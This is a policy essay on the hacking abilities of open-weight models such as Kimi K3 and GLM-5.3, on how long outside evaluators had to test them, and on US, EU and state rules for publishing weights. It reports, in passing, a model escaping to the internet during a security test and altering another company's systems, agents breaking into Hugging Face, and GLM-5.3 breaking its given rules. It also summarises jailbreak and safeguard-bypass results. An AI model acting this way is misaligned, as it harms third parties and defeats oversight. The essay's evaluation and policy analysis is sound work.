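Testing models one at a time may also miss what they can do together. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different*, an independent researcher's account of trying models on simulated break-ins, found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro did not materially advance what open models could do by itself, but did when combined with Z.ai's older GLM 5.1. An attacker can try the combination cheaply because both models are free to download, while a developer preparing a release has no obvious list of other models to test with its own.

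### Kimi K3

Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model on July 16, 2026 and promised the weights by July 27. AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment on July 23, four days before that deadline. This was an improvement, since governments had finished testing GLM-5.2 and R1 only after the weights were out, but the time allowed was very short.

UK AISI and CAISI ran K3 ten times on the 32-step simulated corporate network that AISI had used before. They report that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack once. Four closed models had completed it in earlier tests, the best of them in six or seven out of ten attempts.

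The attempts varied widely around the average. Since one run reached step 32, the other nine must have averaged a little over 15. An attacker who can start again cares more about the one complete run than about the average. If K3's true success rate is 10%, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. But ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 45%.

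K3 was much weaker at writing exploits. The most serious result ExploitBench measures is a model running code of its own choosing on the target. K3 never did this in the benchmark's 41 tasks, while the most capable models did it on 20 tasks on average.

The test network had no active defenders and, as TechInformed points out, was deliberately built with a route for the attack. The testers also gave K3 its initial access. The institutes rightly claimed only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it and got it inside.

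K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The American models ran without their system safeguards, which the public cannot switch off. For a criminal without special access, the American models' lead over K3 is therefore smaller than the difference in scores, and K3 may even be ahead.

The assessment covered only hacking, and the institutes could run only some of their tests because of how K3 was hosted. They did not report fine-tuning the model for harm or testing its knowledge of biology. Moonshot then published the weights under its own licence, which requires large companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement but does not require this for internal use.

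Irregular later tested a copy of K3 that it ran itself. K3 became the first open-weight model to solve a challenge in Irregular's CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. It solved nothing in Irregular's hardest set, in which models must find new flaws in real products.

### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026 without reporting any results of its own on hacking, attacks against agents or safeguards. Within days two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found it as good as leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). CAISI completed its assessment 22 days after release and found the model significantly weaker than the best closed models on benchmarks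 that involve writing exploits and breaking into systems. The results are compatible, since finding a flaw is usually easier than building a reliable attack that uses it.

To test GLM-5.2's safeguards, CAISI sent it 30 requests with an openly criminal purpose, and the model refused most of them even with the best of 30 public jailbreaks. CAISI then gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, which involve building attacks on a browser without any stated bad intention, and it refused none of them. Its refusals seem to depend on how a request is worded, so they mainly stop people who state a criminal purpose. However, none of 31 public attacks for hijacking agents worked on the model.

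Z.ai was much more cautious with GLM-5.3. It announced the model on August 14 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the new abilities created "clear dual-use risks", as quoted by traeai. Selected security partners would first evaluate the model in controlled settings while Z.ai strengthened its safeguards (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the model as already on sale through Z.ai's service during that time, so the restriction apparently applied only to the weights.

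Z.ai published the weights on August 28. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, it wrote that hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected". The largest gains were in building attacks.

| Z.ai's own tests | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (confirming known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench (attacks on a browser component) | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym (attacks completed out of 869, two-hour limit) | 29 | 105 |

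The two models share the same base, so all of this came from further training. As with R1 and R1-0528, a developer more than doubled its models' success rate on a hacking benchmark within months without a new base model. A June test of GLM-5.2 as released could not have shown this gain. OpenAI had found that hacking training barely helped gpt-oss, so researchers can't assume that further training will produce such a gain, but they can't rule it out. Outsiders would have struggled to repeat Z.ai's work, since the company used AI agents to build a large collection of practice environments.

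The GLM-5.3 model card includes capability scores but no results from the security partners, no test of the safeguards and no test of a version modified to cause harm. In November, Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Z.ai, asked developers to do all three kinds of work or something close to it, including outside evaluation. If Z.ai follows that framework for its next model, outsiders will learn much more about it than they did about GLM-5.3.

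Z.ai kept some control through the licence. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) reports that companies selling access to the model need a security review by Z.ai once their revenue passes a certain level. This may make large hosts more careful, but it does not restrain a group running its own copy. Such a group needs serious hardware, as Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) puts the minimum at 217 gigabytes of memory.

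### What outsiders found in GLM-5.3

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17 and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's tests, which found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself and that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

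*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Claude Mythos Preview in 56. On an internal benchmark of 100 harder tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded on four, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on none. The article also reports that researchers working with GLM-5.3 found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read any file on the computer of someone who visited a malicious web page. They gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, and it produced a working exploit after eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and about $20 in fees.

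Anthropic sells a competing product and chose the tests, so its conclusions need checking. Other evidence supports the most important one fairly well. CAISI had earlier measured Mythos Preview at 57.2% on ExploitBench, close to the 54.4% that Z.ai reported for its own model, though the set-ups differed. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on October 30 that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Irregular also found it a capable attacker. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios, never refused, and in separate tests broke the rules it had been given.

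If the ExploitBench result reflects real ability, an attack skill that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell in April was free to download before the end of August, much sooner than expected from the trend before Mythos Preview. Lee and Barry report a longer lag, putting GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on a wider set of hacking tests. Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start of under five months by the first measure and somewhat longer by the second.

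### The dispute over how long to test

Z.ai argued that publication helps defenders, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield". It said its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, and it offered to scan open-source code for maintainers. It could also point to Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July intrusion.

Competition also pushes companies to release models quickly. K3 and GLM-5.3 came out within a month of each other, and a company that waits may lose customers to a rival. CAISI noted that Z.ai's market value had risen about tenfold, to $65 billion, in the six months after its Hong Kong listing. Investors who pay that price expect the company to keep up with its competitors.

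Some observers also think the alarm is exaggerated. The DeepLearning.AI article argued this in August, citing K3's failure to run its own code in any ExploitBench task. That was a fair reading of the evidence on K3, but GLM-5.3 produced 50 complete exploits on the same benchmark, so the article is a poor guide to what open models can do now. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted by traeai, called GLM-5.3 a step towards the "inevitable proliferation" of strong hacking ability. If he is right, a longer test would only delay that spread, though the delay would still help people who have to install security fixes.

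Critics want the delay because attackers get the model on the same day as everyone else. Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, and its own agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before, so the timing of the independent tests is better evidence for the critics than his warning.

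| Assessment | Days after the announcement | Days before or after the weights |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 (preliminary) | 7 | 4 before the deadline |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | 22 | 22 after |
| CAISI on GLM-5.3 | 34 | 20 after |
| Anthropic on GLM-5.3 | 46 | 32 after |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute on GLM-5.3 | 77 | 63 after |

A quick check of one ability seems to take about a week, and a fuller government assessment three to five weeks. Z.ai's two weeks were therefore enough for a preliminary hacking test but not for an assessment like the one CAISI published. Five or six weeks would probably have been enough if testers had received the weights at the start. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers, and it could do the same with weights that a developer sent privately. A longer wait would catch more, but Japan's assessment mostly confirmed what CAISI and Anthropic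 had already found, so the benefit of each extra week probably falls quickly.

The wait would achieve little if no result could change the decision. Moonshot knew four days before release that K3 could attack weakly defended companies and that its safeguards did not hinder it, but published the weights anyway. It may have judged the risk acceptable, which is a defensible view given how far K3 trailed the best closed models, but it had not said beforehand what result would be unacceptable. Meta's framework does define unacceptable results, in general terms. A developer that combined Meta's rule with Moonshot's early access for government testers and OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss after harmful training would be doing far more than any developer in the table, and each of those steps has been tried.

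### Whether anyone has traced serious harm to these models

Investigators have not publicly traced any mass-casualty attack, or any cyberattack on the scale that Meta's framework describes, to the published weights of Llama, DeepSeek, Kimi or GLM. Lesser misuse is very likely, because people use all kinds of models for fraud and spam, and a free model without refusals suits those uses well.

The known cases mostly involve other models or leave the model unidentified. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported that malware sent to government officials used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model to write commands for stealing files. In August 2026 Axios reported that the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An open-source agent is the software around a model and can run on a closed model, so the report doesn't establish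 that open weights were involved.

Investigators can also draw the wrong conclusion from a trace. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which ran OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model on the attacker's own equipment. Researchers at New York University then explained that it was a prototype they had built for a study.

Investigators identified the model in the Ukrainian case because the malware contained prompts and sent them to a hosted copy of Qwen. A more careful group would run the model on its own machines to write the malware beforehand and send only the finished program. The victim would then find ordinary code, with nothing to show whether a person, a closed model or an open one had written it. The groups best able to run a model as large as K3 themselves are also likely to be the best at hiding evidence of what they did.

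Suppose 2% of attacks made with an open model leave a clue that identifies the model. If there have been 500 such attacks, investigators have almost certainly traced at least one. If there have been only 50, there is a 36% chance they have traced none. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore decent evidence against a very large number of attacks, unless the clue rate is much lower than 2%, but weak evidence against a few dozen serious ones.

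Comparisons with closed models are also misleading, because a count of published incidents would make open models look safer even if criminals used both equally often. Anthropic and OpenAI can search their logs and publish reports of criminals they have caught misusing Claude and ChatGPT, but Z.ai has no logs from people who run GLM-5.3 themselves.

When disasters are rare, a short period without one is very weak evidence that the risk is low. If GLM-5.3 had created a 10% yearly chance of a major attack, there would still be a 98% chance of none in the first ten weeks after its release. The longer record of Llama and R1 is more reassuring about models of their ability, but both were much weaker than the models people can download now.

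## What governments require before weights are published

Z.ai chose to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, which gave its partners time to test the model. A government could require such a delay and set its length. The United States, home to most of the leading closed developers, has instead built a voluntary testing programme that excludes open-weight models.

### The American testing programme

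President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order behind the programme, on June 2, 2026. It makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under the order, these provisions can't be read as requiring a licence to publish a model. The order doesn't mention open weights.

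The exemption appeared in the order's implementing guidelines, which officials showed to companies on August 4. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the guidelines cover closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but do not clearly define "state of the art". According to AInauten's *Trump’s AI testing plan is limited and vague*, which summarises Axios' reporting, officials also cannot use the guidelines to restrict an open model after its release. Officials told American companies at the August meeting that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would also be exempt from the tests, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

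The procedure would suit an open release fairly well. CAISI published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 about three weeks after it could download the weights, so 30 days of private access would have been enough for work of that kind. American testers also have practice with models that don't refuse harmful requests. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, says developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and criminals would use a published model in roughly that condition. The main gap is biology, because the order covers only hacking.

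### Why open models are exempt

The guidelines are confidential, so the reasons for the exemption have to come from public remarks. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, spoke at a security conference on the day the companies heard about the exemption. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) quotes him calling open source a "vital" part of American AI, because start-ups might otherwise have no access to advanced systems. He also said that a regulatory regime would strangle the industry and be obsolete within 48 hours. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer gave a more practical reason, saying that a programme that depends on cooperation "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

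Hoefer is probably right that Moonshot would not hand an unreleased model to the NSA, but that doesn't explain why the programme leaves out American developers of open models, such as Meta and the start-up Reflection AI. Cairncross's objection to compulsory regulation would apply equally to closed models, and it doesn't apply to a voluntary test, which developers are free to decline.

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, makes the critics' case with an example from Meta in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). He describes how Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the August guidelines, publishing them would take the newer model out of the programme, even though Meta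 could no longer withdraw it if it found a similar problem.

MacCarthy also answers the objection that testing is pointless because anyone can strip an open model's safeguards. He replies that fine-tuning and distillation can remove a closed model's protections too, so the risk of removal is no reason to leave them out. He is defending safeguards more than testing. A better answer is that a worst-case test measures the model with its safeguards already removed.

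Trump administration officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open models to the framework, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relays a WIRED report, published a week later, of a plan to include them. The Russian summary *Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей до релиза* (2026) adds that the plan would cover open models once they reached the "frontier level" of systems such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

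Much would depend on whether that level stays fixed. If "frontier" means as good as the newest closed models, open models that trail by four to seven months will hardly ever qualify. If it means as good as Mythos Preview was in April 2026, GLM-5.3 came close in August, at least at building browser exploits.

Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the change had happened. In September the guidelines were still secret, and companies didn't have to disclose their results or whether they had taken part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Mitchell heard national security given as one reason for the secrecy. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but saw none for hiding how the programme works.

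### Chinese models and the new Congress

Washington has been concerned more about dependence on Chinese open models than about their misuse. In November two House committees published a report on American companies that rely on these models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites the report's finding that in August 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. It also cites the report's figure that American models can cost up to 30 times more per token. Uren finds the report "a bit handwavy" about specific security risks.

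The administration has also considered making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to a November 18 Reuters report that NDTV published as *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*. Until then, officials had not imposed restrictions. A disclosure rule might change what Airbnb buys, but it would not affect a criminal who downloads Kimi K3.

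In September, legislators in Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)). On December 2, Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance had asked lawmakers to keep open-weight models available, emphasising lower costs.

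Other proposals would give the government more power over releases in general. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state laws. House Republicans hope to pass a lighter bill, co-written by Jay Obernolte, before the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that the House bill would give the federal testing centre a legal basis and $100 million a year.

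CAISI, recently renamed CAISSI, needs the money. It gets 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). If a thorough assessment cost 2 million dollars, as in the worked example, the whole budget would pay for five. The Associated Press also reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which buyers of open models have relied on. The centre published its assessment of GLM-5.3 in September, so the halt must be recent or incomplete.

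Democrats will control both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which she introduced with Obernolte, to expand incident reporting and leave stricter state laws in place. Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee, has promised an early hearing and raised the possibility of requiring testing before release.

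Hassan was responding to a test by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. *A Weak First Lock* (Homeland Security News Wire, 2026) reports that the office's investigators jailbroke four popular hosted chatbots and got a viable attack plan from each in under 12 hours. Supporters of open weights can fairly cite this as evidence that hosted safeguards fail too, but the four providers can still repair theirs. A law modelled on this case could easily miss that officials would have to stop an open model before its weights were released.

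### The EU AI Act

European law requires developers of the most capable open models to test them. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Their developers must document the model for regulators and for businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers that publish weights under a free and open-source licence can skip the documentation but not the other two duties.

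The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines don't count a licence as "free and open-source" if it has special terms for large users. DeepSeek-R1's MIT licence should qualify, but the Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 licences probably don't, because they put extra conditions on large companies selling access to the models.

A developer loses the exemption altogether if its model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for possible harm on a scale that affects the whole EU. The law presumes such a risk once training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, though a developer can contest this and the Commission can also designate models below the line. The developer must then:

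- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model against theft.

Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will. In the Act's preamble, lawmakers wrote that early notice matters especially for models due for open release, because compliance may be harder to ensure afterwards. This is the argument that release is irreversible, but lawmakers used it only to justify earlier notice, and nobody has to approve the release. The Commission can fine developers and order them to recall a model, but a recall would do little about copies already downloaded.

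The details of testing are in a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. Developers that sign it agree to examine four dangers, including weapons and hacking, and to report to the EU's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. Their testers must draw out as much of the model's ability as realistic misusers could. Safeguards must be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the developer plans to distribute the model. To meet both conditions for a model with public weights, a developer would probably need something like OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss.

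The code requires developers to guard weights against theft only until they publish them. It also exempts models less capable than one that anyone can already download. This exemption applies the marginal-risk argument to security, which is reasonable because a thief would gain little.

Meta refused to sign the code, and no leading Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. These companies must still obey the Act, but they have to show that they comply in some other way.

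The compute threshold also misses some important models. A common estimate of the operations used in training is

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek's technical report gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens for V3, the base model for R1. That implies about 3.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations of training compute, a third of the threshold. The Commission would have had to designate R1 by name to make DeepSeek test it.

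Most people who alter an open model are exempt as well. Under the Commission's guidelines, they take on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. For V3, which took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train, a third would cost nearly 3 million dollars at 3 dollars an hour, whereas removing a model's refusals can cost less than 200 dollars. The exemption spares a clinic that fine-tunes a model on its letters from these duties, but it also means the original developer must do almost all the testing the law can require.

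### American states and China

California, New York and Illinois have laws for frontier developers. California's, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It counts making a model available for copying or modification as deployment, which includes publishing its weights. Developers with more than 500 million dollars in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. The state does not set a standard that models must meet, and it cannot stop a release. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, likewise relies on published safety plans and incident reports.

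California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get from a source other than an AI model. A developer can therefore discount what its model reveals if the same information is in a textbook, but not if it is available only from a rival's open weights. The two sides of the marginal-risk dispute disagree about whether the baseline should include other AI models, and few official texts choose between them so clearly.

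China's binding rules apply to services, not to publishing weights on Hugging Face for foreign programmers. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment, which deals mostly with forbidden content. The national cybersecurity standards committee's AI Safety Governance Framework is guidance. It warns that flaws in a base model pass to models built on it, but does not require developers to test for weapons or hacking skills before they publish weights. The framework that Z.ai's staff helped write calls for considerably more than this.

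### What should trigger a test

Özcan and colleagues, writing for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, propose tiered release, in which risk assessment results determine how open a model may be. A model like Kimi K3 might go only to vetted users or stay on the developer's servers until defences improved. The tiers would need published cut-off scores, because otherwise each developer could place its own model in the most open tier.

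The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* aims to increase the number of American open models. It proposes protecting companies from antitrust law if they agree to publish weights on a schedule, after an independent evaluation of the risks. This protection would give developers a reason to accept testing, which a voluntary programme does not. The schedule is the weak part, because a company that has promised weights by a certain month will press the evaluator to finish. The scheme would be much safer if the evaluator could postpone a release without costing the company its legal protection.

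| Rule or proposal | What triggers testing | How openness changes it |
|---|---|---|
| American guidelines, August 2026 | Hacking ability | Open models are exempt |
| EU AI Act | Training compute, or designation | No exemption above the threshold |
| California | Training compute, with more duties above a revenue level | No change |
| Amodei's proposal | Capability | No change |
| Tse and colleagues | Capability | Open models reach the threshold sooner |
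| Özcan and colleagues | Capability | Test results decide how open the model may be |
| Manhattan Institute | Joining the scheme | Evaluation comes before each open release |

None of the laws in the table sets a lower threshold for open weights. A rule based on capability alone, like Amodei's, could have much the same effect as a lower threshold if testers examined open models with the safeguards removed.

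### Cost, displacement and foreign weights

Small developers worry about the cost of testing, but compute thresholds address this fairly well. At the price and efficiency assumed above, training a model with 10^25 operations costs about $25 million, so a $2 million test would add 8%. At California's threshold, it would add less than 1%. For a model the size of V3, which cost about $8 million on the same assumptions, it would add 24%. A threshold low enough to cover V3 would be a significant burden unless the government ran the test or paid for it.

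Revenue thresholds are harder to defend for open weights, because a start-up with few customers can publish a dangerous model as permanently as Meta can. Secret guidelines also hurt small companies more than large ones. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics fear the confidential guidelines let Washington decide who gets a head start.

A more serious objection is that customers could switch to Chinese models if American developers had to wait and Chinese developers did not. OpenRouter's figures suggest that many already have. A 30-day delay would matter most between close rivals. It is about a quarter of the four-month lead that the best closed models have on general ability, but more than half of the 57 days that DeepSeek-V3.2 spent ahead of Kimi K2.5.

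One answer is to apply the rule to every model on the market, wherever its developer is based, as the EU does. Developers may then choose not to offer their models there. Since 2024 Meta's licences for its Llama models that handle images have excluded people and companies based in the EU. Meta blamed unpredictable regulation, though its main objection at the time seems to have been to privacy rules. European firms that obeyed the licence could not use the models, but anyone willing to ignore it could still download them.

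A foreign company may publish weights in defiance of a rule, or without having heard of it. MacCarthy argues that a ban would still have an effect, because most people get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which are all subject to American law. This is a good point about very large models such as GLM-5.3, which many users could run only on rented hardware. But copies reappear after takedowns, as happened with WizardLM 2, and a company that rents out bare servers may not know which model a customer is running. A ban would deter ordinary businesses and casual misusers much more than a professional group with its own machines.

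MacCarthy accepts that developers and servers abroad remain a problem, and he proposes cooperating with China on narrow dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He would also require companies to pass an American safety test before selling in the United States, which would give Chinese companies a reason to take part. This requirement would matter to Moonshot and Z.ai, which sell hosted access to their models. It would give the United States much less influence over a company that only publishes weights, since that company earns nothing directly when an American firm downloads and runs them.
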